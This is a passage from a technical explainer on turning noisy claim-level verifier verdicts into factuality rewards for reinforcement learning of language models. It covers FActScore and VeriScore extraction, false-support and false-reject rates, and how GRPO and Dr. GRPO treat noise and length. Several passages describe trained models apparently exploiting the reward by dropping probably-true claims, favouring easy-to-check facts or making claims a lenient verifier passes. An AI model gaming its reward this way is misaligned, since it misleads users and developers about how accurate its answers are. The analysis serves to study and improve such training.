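# Turning noisy claim verdicts into a factuality reward for a whole response

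## How a response becomes claims, verdicts and a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent answers that mix true and false statements. Factuality training tries to raise the share of true statements. In its reinforcement-learning form, the model writes answers, a program gives each answer a score (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. School mathematics is easy to score because a program can compare the final result with the known one. A biography several paragraphs long has no answer key, so its statements have to be checked one by one and the results combined into a single number. Developers have tried several ways of combining them.

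*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the difficulty. One sentence in a model's biography of the performer Ylona Garcia credits her with appearances in three television shows. The sentence breaks down into eight statements. Human checkers using Wikipedia found support for four of them, including that she appeared in a show called ASAP and that ASAP is a TV show. They found no support for her appearances in the other two shows. They marked the last two statements, that those other two are TV shows, as irrelevant because they only matter if she was in them. The sentence therefore scores 4 of 8 by Min and colleagues' method, or 4 of 6 if the irrelevant statements are left out. A program that only looked up whether the shows exist would probably pass those two statements as well and score the sentence 6 of 8.

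Automatic checkers also sometimes accept unsupported claims and reject correct ones, but training still has to turn their verdicts into a number. Wikipedia describes Samuel Oboh as a Canadian architect. Several of the checkers that Min and colleagues tried accepted the unsupported statement that he is Nigerian, because the language model inside them linked his name to that nationality. Another checker rejected the correct statement that he is an architect, because it turned the statement into a question about his job and got the answer "Vice President", which didn't match "Architect".

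A *claim* is a single checkable statement extracted from a response. The *claim verifier* automatically compares each claim with evidence and gives a *verdict* of supported or not supported. T is the number of claims in a response, and S is the number marked supported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation. *Precision* is S divided by T. *True precision* is the share of claims that are actually true, which nobody observes during training.

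### Splitting the text into claims

Scoring a long answer by its atomic claims goes back to FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues. Earlier work had often scored whole sentences, which are too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In FActScore, a language model splits each sentence into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and the score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. Even the splitting involves judgement, since human experts who reviewed the model's lists divided statements further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

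This method suits biographies, but *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes what goes wrong with other kinds of text. An extractor that takes everything turns opinions and personal anecdotes into claims, and it can turn one remark into several. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024), a descendant of FActScore, split a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The remark therefore counts four times in the score, whatever the verdicts are.

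Song and colleagues built VeriScore in response. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the time, place and names needed to look it up, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" or "the treaty" with a name. It finds about two claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

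### Evidence and verdicts

For each claim, FActScore retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. A language model then judges the claim against the evidence. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the results back every part of it and contradict none.

"Not supported" is a much weaker finding than "false". Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against their search results. The annotators found 176 supported and 9 contradicted, and the results were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore merges the last two groups into one verdict, so by the human labels, the search was inconclusive for about 94% of its "not supported" claims. Some of these look reasonable, such as the claim that spreading a load over several axles reduces the stress on individual parts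 of a train. Song and colleagues also rechecked 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. They confirmed one from the full web page and found a weak contradiction for another through further searching. Wikipedia has similar gaps. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported ChatGPT statements about obscure people and found that other websites supported 3 of them.

Two rates describe how a verifier errs. The *false-support rate*, a, is the probability that it marks a false claim supported. The *false-reject rate*, b, is the probability that it marks a true claim not supported. A true claim therefore earns the mark "supported" with probability 1 − b, and a false claim earns it with probability a. The gap between these two probabilities is the *signal factor*:

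$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

J is the share of a true difference between claims that remains, on average, after the verifier's errors. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that passes everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so J = 0 and its verdicts carry no information about whether a claim is true.

Song and colleagues do not report a and b, but their F1 scores allow an estimate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and their best prompted version of GPT-4o scored 0.841 on supported claims and 0.731 on unsupported ones. If both scores cover the same 320 claims, 176 supported and 144 not, the only error rates that fit are a ≈ 0.40 and b ≈ 0.04, which give J ≈ 0.56. The verifier therefore rejected about 4% of the claims that human annotators accepted, and accepted about 40% of those they did not. Measured against the truth, b will be higher, because the annotators judged claims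 from the same snippets as the verifier and also withheld support from true claims that the snippets did not mention.

Like VeriScore, the ChatGPT-based verifier that Min and colleagues tested leaned towards leniency, and most of its errors were unsupported facts that it passed. On biographies by ChatGPT, it was better at picking out unsupported claims than a small LLaMA model paired with a second, statistical check (F1 of 80.2 against 70.5). But its estimate of overall precision was 6.8 points off, while the weaker verifier's was only 0.4 points off because its mistakes went both ways and cancelled out in the total. This cancellation helps when ranking models over hundreds of answers. The next section discusses whether it also helps in training, which compares a handful of answers to one prompt.

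### Checking fast enough to train on

Later work often uses VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main metric, and Amatya and colleagues use it to compare the long answers of five differently trained models. However, the original version was built for evaluation and was slow and expensive. With closed models extracting the claims and judging them, checking 400 answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each.

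Much of the earlier factuality training could use slow checking because it was offline. Developers sampled answers, scored them once, and trained on that fixed collection. But as Amatya and colleagues note, the model changes as it learns, so the answers in the collection may resemble its current writing less and less. Online training scores fresh answers at every step, so the verdicts have to arrive before the next update.

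Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made VeriScore fast enough to use in training. The original works through a response largely in sequence. Their version sends all sentences to the extractor in one batch, runs the web searches in parallel, and batches the verdicts too, using eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 graphics processors. This cut the time per response from about 2 minutes to under 5 seconds. Their training run used roughly 4,000 prompts with four answers to each. Checking those 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at the old speed and about 22 hours at the new one. They kept the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, so that the model was not evaluated with exactly the same checker used to train it.

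Other methods also get around the bottleneck. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore to create a faster metric. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces live search with a checklist of facts prepared beforehand and a separate model that estimates truthfulness, and computes its reward from both. This is faster, but the reward can only be as good as the checklist and the model.

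### From reward to update

Once the verdicts are in, an aggregation rule turns S and T into a number. That number, alone or together with other terms such as a judge's opinion of the answer's relevance, is the reward R. The reward does not act on the model directly. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a *rollout group*, and what counts is how each response did compared with the rest. For a group of G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, the *advantage* of response i is

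$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation within the group. A positive advantage makes the update raise the probability of the response's tokens (the word fragments of which it consists), and a negative one makes it lower them. The algorithm clips the size of the change, so that one step cannot move the model too far. Every token of a response gets the same advantage. If an answer with four true claims and one false one beats its group, the update reinforces the false claim along with the others.

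Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much influence each prompt has on training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of eight answers to a right-or-wrong question that split 7 to 1. If the odd one out is wrong, its advantage is −0.875 before the division and −2.65 after it. In an even split, the division only takes each answer from ±0.5 to ±1. The guide concludes that nearly decided prompts get larger advantages than contested ones. That is true of the odd answer out, but across the whole group, the division gives every prompt's advantages the same spread.

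The division gives every group the same spread, however close together its rewards were. This matters for factuality rewards, which are usually fractions and not just 0 or 1. A group with rewards 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80 and a group with rewards 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82 both end up with the advantages −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update therefore weights both groups equally, even though the differences in the second are fifteen times smaller and could come from one or two wrong verdicts.

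*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves the division out:

$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

Dr. GRPO also removes a second division. Standard GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each response, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer and −0.002 in a 500-token one. This makes the penalty per token smaller for long bad answers and the reward per token larger for short good ones. In an experiment on mathematics questions with a small Qwen model, answers under standard GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, this growth was limited and wrong answers became much shorter. The experiment changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and results from mathematics questions marked right or wrong may not carry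 over to biographies. Still, it means that a model trained for factuality may grow wordier for reasons unrelated to how its reward counts claims. Chen and colleagues used the variant without the divisions, with four responses per group.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four answers to the same request for information, and that someone knows which of their claims are true.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | All claims (T) |
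|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| C | 24 | 26 | 50 |

A perfect verifier would report the first column of numbers as S. The figures are invented, but C is plausible, since the untrained model in Chen and colleagues' experiments averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per response. The longer answers are less accurate, consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that facts late in a response are wrong more often than early ones. Going from D to A adds three true claims and one false one, from A to B eight true and seven false, and from B to C twelve true and eighteen false.

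Answer A is short and mostly right. B has three times as many true claims as A, but also seven more errors, which the reader has no means of spotting. C has the most true claims of the four, but more than half of its content is false. D has no errors but gives the reader almost no information. If these four answers make up a rollout group and their rewards differ, subtracting the mean pushes at least one of them down, so the update cannot favour them all. The aggregation rule determines which answers are pushed down, and the published rules differ even on which answer ranks first.

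## When verdict errors average out and when they bias the advantage

A training update depends on how the scores of a few answers differ. Verifier errors can add random noise to every score, which shrinks as the number of claims grows. They can also shift some answers' scores more than others', a bias that having more claims does not remove.

### The mean and the spread of a noisy score

The formulas in this section are worked out here from simple assumptions and do not come from a published paper. Suppose a response has T claims and a share p of them is true. The verifier's error rates a and b are the same for every claim, an error on one claim makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, and the extractor makes no mistakes. The expected number of supported claims is then

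$$E[S] = T\,[\,p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a\,]$$

and dividing by T gives the expected observed precision:

$$E[S/T] = a + (1-a-b)\,p = a + Jp$$

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, J is 0.75. An answer with true precision 0.6 gets an observed precision of 0.50 on average, because the verifier wrongly rejects 12% of the answer's claims and wrongly passes 2%. An answer with true precision 0.7 gets 0.575 on average, so the true gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.075.

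Individual answers scatter around these averages. A verdict on a true claim is like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance b(1 − b), and a verdict on a false claim has variance a(1 − a). The average over the claims in the answer is

$$v = p\,b(1-b) + (1-p)\,a(1-a)$$

Variances of independent verdicts add up, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = T\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Var}(S/T) = \frac{v}{T}$$

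For p = 0.6 and the same error rates, v is 0.115, which gives these standard deviations:

| Claims (T) | Average S | Standard deviation of S | Standard deviation of S/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.4 | 0.05 |

With the same verifier, precision becomes steadier as answers get longer, while the count becomes less steady. The count's error falls from about 30% of the average to about 10%, but a reward based on the raw count includes the absolute error, which grows.

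How much this matters depends on the size of the gap the verifier has to detect. Suppose two answers have 20 claims each, with true precisions of 0.7 and 0.6. By the normal approximation, the worse answer scores higher about 18% of the time, and the two tie another 14%. With 50 claims each, the worse answer scores higher only about 11% of the time. Averaging over more claims helps, but a gap of ten percentage points is still hard to detect from one pair of answers.

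### Errors that come together

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Let r be the correlation between the errors on any two claims in the same answer. A positive r means that when the verifier is too lenient on one claim, it tends to be too lenient on the others as well, and likewise when it is too strict. The variance of S then contains T(T − 1) extra covariance terms of about rv each, and the variance of precision becomes

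$$\operatorname{Var}(S/T) \approx \frac{v}{T}\,[\,1 + (T-1)\,r\,]$$

This expression is exact if all claims have the same error variance, and slightly too high if the variance differs between true and false claims. As T grows, it approaches rv rather than zero. With r = 0.1 and the numbers above, the standard deviation of precision is 0.18 at 5 claims, 0.13 at 20 and 0.12 at 50, and adding more claims never brings it below about 0.11. Fifty claims with this correlation reduce the noise about as much as eight or nine independent ones. In the comparison of two answers with true precisions of 0.7 and 0.6, the worse one now scores higher about 30% of the time at both 20 and 50 claims.

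Verdict errors in one answer are likely to be correlated rather than cancel out, because the claims are usually about one subject and the verifier often judges them from the same pages. FActScore takes all its passages from a single Wikipedia article, so a thin article can cause it to reject many true claims at once. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes the opposite error. A paragraph can mix the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, one known from American football and the other a swimmer. Because FActScore checks each claim without regard to the rest of the paragraph, it finds support for all of them in Wikipedia and gives the paragraph 100%.

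The value r = 0.1 is only an illustration. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) measured a related correlation. A language model judged whether each response met the criteria in a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. Across responses to the same prompt, the verdicts on two criteria had an average correlation of 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. This figure mixes real quality with shared error, because a good response meets many criteria at once, so r could be lower or higher.

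Their work also shows why rerunning the verifier is a poor remedy for verdict errors. Their judge, GPT-5.5, gave three independent verdicts on each item, and a single verdict differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time. This rate measures consistency, so a mistake that the judge makes all three times doesn't count against it, and averaging the three verdicts leaves that mistake in place.

### What comparing answers removes

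For a precision reward, subtracting the group's mean removes part of the verifier's error. Write the observed precision of answer i as a + Jpᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the chance error. If a and J are the same for every answer in the group, subtracting the mean leaves

$$A_i = J\,(p_i - \bar p) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

where the bars denote group means. The false-support rate a has disappeared as a separate term, although it still lowers J. If the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, J cancels too, at least when the chance errors are small. Yazdani and colleagues state the general result: adding a constant to all rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the standardised advantages unchanged.

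The four answers D, A, B and C from the previous section have true precisions of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.48. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, their expected observed precisions are 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.41. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for both sets: +1.41, +0.40, −0.61 and −1.21. Without the division, the noisy advantages are three quarters as large as they would be with a perfect verifier.

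Subtracting the mean is itself harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with G answers, it is the same as subtracting the average of the *other* answers from each answer's reward and then multiplying every result by the same factor, (G − 1)/G. With four answers, the factor is 3/4, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

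Which verifier is better depends on whether it is used to publish a model's score or to train on precision. Min and colleagues' weaker verifier estimated overall precision well because its errors in the two directions cancelled. This happens when a(1 − p) = bp, meaning the verifier passes as many false claims as it rejects true ones. Compare two invented verifiers on answers with true precision near 0.6. One has a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and reports exactly 0.60 on average. The other has a = 0.3 and b = 0, and reports 0.72, which is 12 points too high. The first is preferable for publishing a score because it is unbiased. The second is much better for training on precision because its J is 0.7 rather than 0.5, its chance errors are smaller, and its constant excess drops out in the subtraction. Relative to the noise, a given difference in true precision produces about twice as large a difference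 in its reported scores as in the first verifier's. Min and colleagues point out in their evaluation that a verifier can be good on individual claims and still be worse on the aggregate if it always errs in one direction. Training that compares answers can tolerate this bias as long as it is the same for all of them.

The part of the correlation between errors that all answers to a prompt share also drops out. If the search engine finds little about an obscure person, the verifier has a higher b for all four answers about that person, which lowers J for the group but favours no answer. Correlation specific to one answer is harmful, and it can arise, for instance, when the answer dwells on a period of the person's life that the retrieved pages do not cover.

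### What the comparison leaves in place

The cancellation of a depends on every answer receiving it once. A count reward breaks this condition, because

$$E[S] = aT + J\,(pT)$$

Here pT is the number of true claims. The term aT grows with the length of the answer, so it differs between answers in the group and subtracting the group mean does not remove it. A true claim adds 1 − b to the expected count and a false claim adds a. A false claim therefore increases the expected reward whenever a is above zero, whereas under a perfect verifier it would add nothing.

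With a = 0.05, the 26 false claims in answer C contribute only 1.3 of its expected count of 20.5. But with the rates estimated in the previous section from Song and colleagues' figures for VeriScore, a ≈ 0.40 and b ≈ 0.04, C's expected count is 33.4, and 10.4 of that comes from false claims. An answer with 12 true claims and no false ones would score 11.5, and the same answer with 18 false claims added would score 18.7. Having more claims doesn't reduce this bias either, because the unearned part of the score grows in proportion to the number of false claims.

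Precision has its own weak point, which is that error rates can differ from answer to answer. Suppose two answers both have a true precision of 0.6 and a = 0.05, but the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the true claims in one and 40% in the other. This could happen if one answer keeps to well-known facts and the other gives details that appear only deep inside long web pages. The expected observed precisions are

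$$0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.6 = 0.56 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 + 0.55 \times 0.6 = 0.38$$

The two answers are equally accurate, so any consistent ranking of them is wrong. With 5 claims in each answer and independent errors, the well-documented answer scores higher about 65% of the time, and the two tie another 26%. It scores higher about 92% of the time with 20 claims each, and more than 99% with 50. The answer with the obscure details would need a true precision of 0.93 to match its score on average. Averaging over more claims reduces the random error but not the bias, so the wrong ranking becomes more certain. A model trained on this reward would learn to prefer facts that are easy to look up.

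Such error rates can vary widely across the criteria in a checklist reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's "gain" as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for responses that don't. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain equals J. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the mean gain was 0.71, with a variance across criteria of 0.136 (a standard deviation of 0.37). Some of that spread probably comes from estimating each gain on a small set of responses. The paper also shows algebraically that comparing two responses cancels the common baseline but not the unequal gains. Using continuous scores, the judge correctly ranked 99.0% of pairs when the unequal gains favoured the better response and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

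Measuring the error rates and computing (S/T − a)/J for each answer corrects the average, but it also divides the chance error by J. With J = 0.55, the noise becomes 1.8 times as large. Fan and colleagues tried the equivalent correction for checklists, using true labels to measure the gains. On one dataset, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for continuous scores and from 31.4% to 30.7% for yes-or-no verdicts. On another, the share for yes-or-no verdicts rose slightly, from 2.3% to 3.0%. They attribute the losses partly to the amplified noise. Someone training on web-checked claims would also have to estimate the error rates, so the correction looks even less promising there.

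Verifier errors also change the balance between factuality and the other terms in the reward. Amatya and colleagues describe the full reward of Chen and colleagues as the sum of a precision-like term, a term for detail and a judge's score for relevance. Errors multiply differences in the precision term by J but leave the relevance score unchanged. Suppose one answer leads by 0.20 in true precision and trails by 0.18 in relevance. With a perfect verifier it wins by 0.02. With J = 0.75 its lead in precision shrinks to 0.15, so it loses by 0.03. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't correct this, because it rescales both terms equally. A verifier with J = 0.56 effectively cuts the developer's chosen weight for precision by 44%. Multiplying that weight by 1/J would compensate on average, provided J were known and similar across topics.

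### Groups with no real difference

Sometimes all the answers to a prompt are equally good, and their rewards differ only because of verifier errors. Take four answers with 20 claims each and a true precision of 0.6, and suppose the verifier happens to support 10, 12, 11 and 9 claims. The rewards are 0.50, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. Standard GRPO turns them into advantages of −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 and −1.34, which are as large as those in a group with real differences. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages stay between −0.075 and +0.075.

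For such a group, dividing by the standard deviation undoes the benefit of averaging. With 50 claims per answer, the chance differences between answers would be more than a third smaller, but GRPO would stretch them back to the same size. When all answers have the same length and error rates, these differences push training in no consistent direction, so their effects mostly cancel over many prompts, but they still add noise to every update. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, warn about the same problem with checklist rewards, where inconsistent scores become noisy advantages, especially when the sampled responses have nearly identical rewards.

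On a topic where the verifier can barely tell true from false claims, J may be 0.1, and most of the spread in the rewards is noise. Because J cancels in standard GRPO, this group still gets full weight. Dr. GRPO shrinks the real signal in proportion to J and leaves the noise at its original size, so it does not inflate the group's influence. That favours leaving the division out when verifier quality varies between topics. However, Dr. GRPO's changes increase the variance of the training gradient, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

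*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the effect of this division a question-level difficulty bias: questions whose rewards barely vary, because they are very easy or very hard, get more weight than the plain objective would give them. Bay and Yearick work out how much more for rewards that are simply right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the reward's standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

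and the strength of the update is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight, an even split has σ = 0.50 and a 7 to 1 split has σ = 0.33. The lopsided group therefore gets 66% of the even group's weight under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. So GRPO still learns most from evenly split groups, but less markedly than it would without the division.

When a yes-or-no reward marks every answer to a question right, or every answer wrong, σ is zero and the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Precision rewards almost never tie. In the example with 20 claims per answer, all four counts would match only about 1% of the time, so nearly every group produces an update even if there is nothing to learn from it.

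A trainer could skip groups whose rewards lie close together, but this can bias the advantage. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected reward on a prompt over all groups, but may be biased over only the groups the filter keeps. For yes-or-no rewards, the filter makes good answers to hard prompts look less exceptional than they are, and bad answers to easy prompts look less bad. The paper extends the result to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, with a filter that requires some minimum gap between the rewards of two answers. A bias arises whenever the filter changes the average group mean, but the paper proves its direction only for expected rewards near 0 or 1. With four answers and a minimum gap of 0.1, the expected reward must be at most 0.025 or at least 0.975, which excludes almost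 every realistic precision. The filter might still be worth having, but its effect on a factuality reward would have to be measured.

### The division by response length

Standard GRPO also divides each response's training signal by its number of tokens. This biases training towards short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the same division in all five open-source implementations it examined of PPO, an older training algorithm, although PPO's formula does not include it. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

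With a precision reward, the length bias can reverse the order of the penalties. Suppose each claim takes 20 tokens, so that answers D, A, B and C have 20, 100, 400 and 1,000 tokens. Dividing the advantages computed earlier by these lengths gives the push per token:

| Answer | True precision | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | +1.41 | +0.0707 |
| A | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.0040 |
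| B | 0.60 | −0.61 | −0.0015 |
| C | 0.48 | −1.21 | −0.0012 |

C is the least accurate answer, but each of its tokens gets a smaller penalty than each of B's. D makes a single claim, and each of its tokens gets a push almost 18 times as large as each of A's. A perfect verifier would produce the same table, so none of this comes from wrong verdicts. But it can look like a verifier problem, because answers may grow longer or shorter and inspecting the verdicts wouldn't reveal why.

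Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and traces much of it to training on incorrect responses. A model that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model during training and found that under GRPO's averaging, incorrect answers were considerably longer than correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance within a single update, but that it matters more in a related algorithm, GSPO. That balance may be harder to reach with a precision reward, where good answers tend to be shorter, as in the table. All of these findings come from reasoning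 tasks with a correct final answer.

### Evidence from checklist rewards

Checklist rewards are a useful comparison because they also combine many imperfect verdicts into one number. Bhattarai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific documents, with 5 to 10 weighted criteria per question, and derived a formula for how noise averages out. If each criterion's score has an independent error with mean zero and variance τ², the variance of the reward is τ²/M_eff, where

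$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and M_eff is the effective number of criteria. When the weights are equal, M_eff is the actual number of criteria, which matches the v/T formula for precision; otherwise it is smaller. Bhattarai and colleagues call this a heuristic and stress that systematic or correlated errors do not average out. They did not test it, and they did not have humans check their judge's reliability.

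By the formula, overlapping claims can lower the effective number of criteria behind a precision score. SAFE, for example, split one remark about Longwood House into four claims. Suppose an answer makes five separate remarks, and the extractor turns one into four overlapping claims and each of the others into one claim. If the verifier gets those four claims right or wrong together, the remark behaves like a single criterion with weight 4. T rises from 5 to 8, but the effective number falls from 5 to 64/20 = 3.2, so the score has less evidence behind it even though it counts more claims.

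Yazdani and colleagues added noise to verdicts on purpose and found that errors on a minority of criteria can greatly change the direction of the update. They treated the judge's verdicts on sampled responses as correct, flipped some of them, and measured the cosine similarity between the GRPO advantages computed from the two versions. A similarity of 100% means that the noisy and clean verdicts push the responses in the same direction, and 0% means that the two directions are unrelated. In one experiment, they confined the noise to a fixed 30% of the criteria and tested three noise levels. For the plain share of criteria met, which was the reward closest to precision, the similarity across four datasets was 52% to 69% at a noise level of 0.1, 35% to 50% at 0.2, and 21% to 31% at 0.3.

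A second experiment compared noise spread evenly over all criteria with noise concentrated on some of them, keeping the expected number of flipped verdicts equal. Yazdani and colleagues report only the difference between the plain share and their own method, which estimates from the verdicts how informative each criterion is. The results therefore show when reweighting helps, but not which kind of noise does more damage to the plain share. With noise on 30% of the criteria, their method came 5.1 points closer to the clean advantages than the plain share did, and it was better in all 19 combinations of dataset, model and group size. With noise spread evenly over all criteria, it was 0.8 points worse. When the judge was too lenient towards longer responses, it was 1.2 points worse, and worse in all 19 combinations. Those errors depend on the response, so discounting particular criteria cannot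 correct them.

Noise tied to length is the case most relevant to claims, because a model writing freely chooses how many claims to make and which ones. Its choice changes the spread of the score, the number of false claims the verifier could accept, and possibly the error rates. Two answers to the same prompt may also have few claims in common, which leaves little basis for learning which claims the verifier judges badly. A checklist, by contrast, has the same criteria for every response to a prompt, and the model cannot add to it. The share met and the number met therefore give the same ranking, and the counterpart of the aT term is a constant that cancels.

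## Rewarding the share of supported claims

The simplest factuality reward is precision, R = S/T. The early systems that used it trained offline. They ranked a model's own answers by precision and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The models became more precise, mostly by making fewer unsupported claims. But a model can also raise its precision by leaving out claims that are probably true, and ranking by precision does not distinguish this from leaving out unsupported ones.

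### Training on a model's own ranked answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to generate ten short biographies of each of 296 people. For 150 medical conditions, they asked the model six questions about each and sampled six answers per question. They scored every response by FActScore's method and formed all possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, they preferred the response with the higher precision, and they discarded ties. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so the biographies alone produced up to 13,320 pairs.

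They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability the starting model assigns to it, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a pair with precisions of 0.80 and 0.78 counts as much as a pair with 1.00 and 0.20, even though a single wrong verdict could have reversed the order of the first pair.

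Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, extended the idea from biographies to general instructions, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They first used the model to identify which instructions called for facts. For each of those, they sampled four answers and paired the one with the largest share of supported claims with the one with the smallest. They discarded a pair if the model's own helpfulness ratings of the two answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, differed by more than 0.5, which left 3,315 pairs.

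Both systems rank answers that the model wrote itself, and a pilot experiment in *FLAME* suggests this matters. A small Llama model given retrieved Wikipedia passages wrote more accurate biographies than the same model without them. But when Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the retrieval-based answers over its unaided ones, precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. They suspect the model learned to state unfamiliar things because the preferred answers contained facts it did not know.

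The table shows both systems' results. The starting point is a model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. The *FLAME* rows are for the version trained only on factuality pairs.

| System and task | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian, Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 56.8% → 81.2% |
| Tian, Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 70.1% → 89.5% |
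| Tian, Llama-1, medical | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 63.0% → 70.7% |
| Tian, Llama-2, medical | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 63.5% → 78.3% |
| FLAME, biographies | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 | 44.7% → 47.1% |
| FLAME, Alpaca Fact | 16.7 → 17.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 | 38.6% → 48.2% |
| FLAME, FAVA | 21.2 → 20.0 | 25.8 → 15.9 | 54.4% → 57.9% |

Alpaca Fact and FAVA are sets of varied questions that call for factual answers. The total number of claims fell in six of the seven rows, but the number of supported claims fell in only two, both slightly, so these models did not simply write less. This is probably because DPO only compares answers that the starting model produced, and a model that writes paragraphs rarely produces a one-line biography.

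*FLAME*'s models wrote longer answers with fewer checkable claims. Answers grew 23% longer on Alpaca Fact and 21% longer on FAVA, while the number of claims fell by 20% and 24%, respectively.

Tian and colleagues also had people check the Llama-1 answers. On biographies, the human ratings rose by 26 points and the automatic score by 25. On medical questions, the human ratings rose by 18 points and the automatic score by 27. Uniform verdict errors can only shrink a true difference, so they cannot explain why the automatic score rose 50% more than the human ratings on medical questions. The model may have learned to make claims that the verifier passes too easily, but the human raters also counted the facts themselves, which could explain some of the gap.

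*FLAME*'s full version combines factuality pairs with ordinary helpfulness pairs and also changes the supervised stage. Its biographies had a precision of 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for standard training, and slightly more supported claims (25.9 compared with 24.6). Amatya and colleagues later reproduced the gain in factuality, but not the finding that the method doesn't reduce helpfulness.

### When one more claim raises precision

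Suppose an answer has T claims with a true precision of p, and the model considers adding a claim that is true with probability q. Under a perfect verifier, the expected change in the reward is

$$\frac{pT + q}{T+1} - p = \frac{q-p}{T+1}$$

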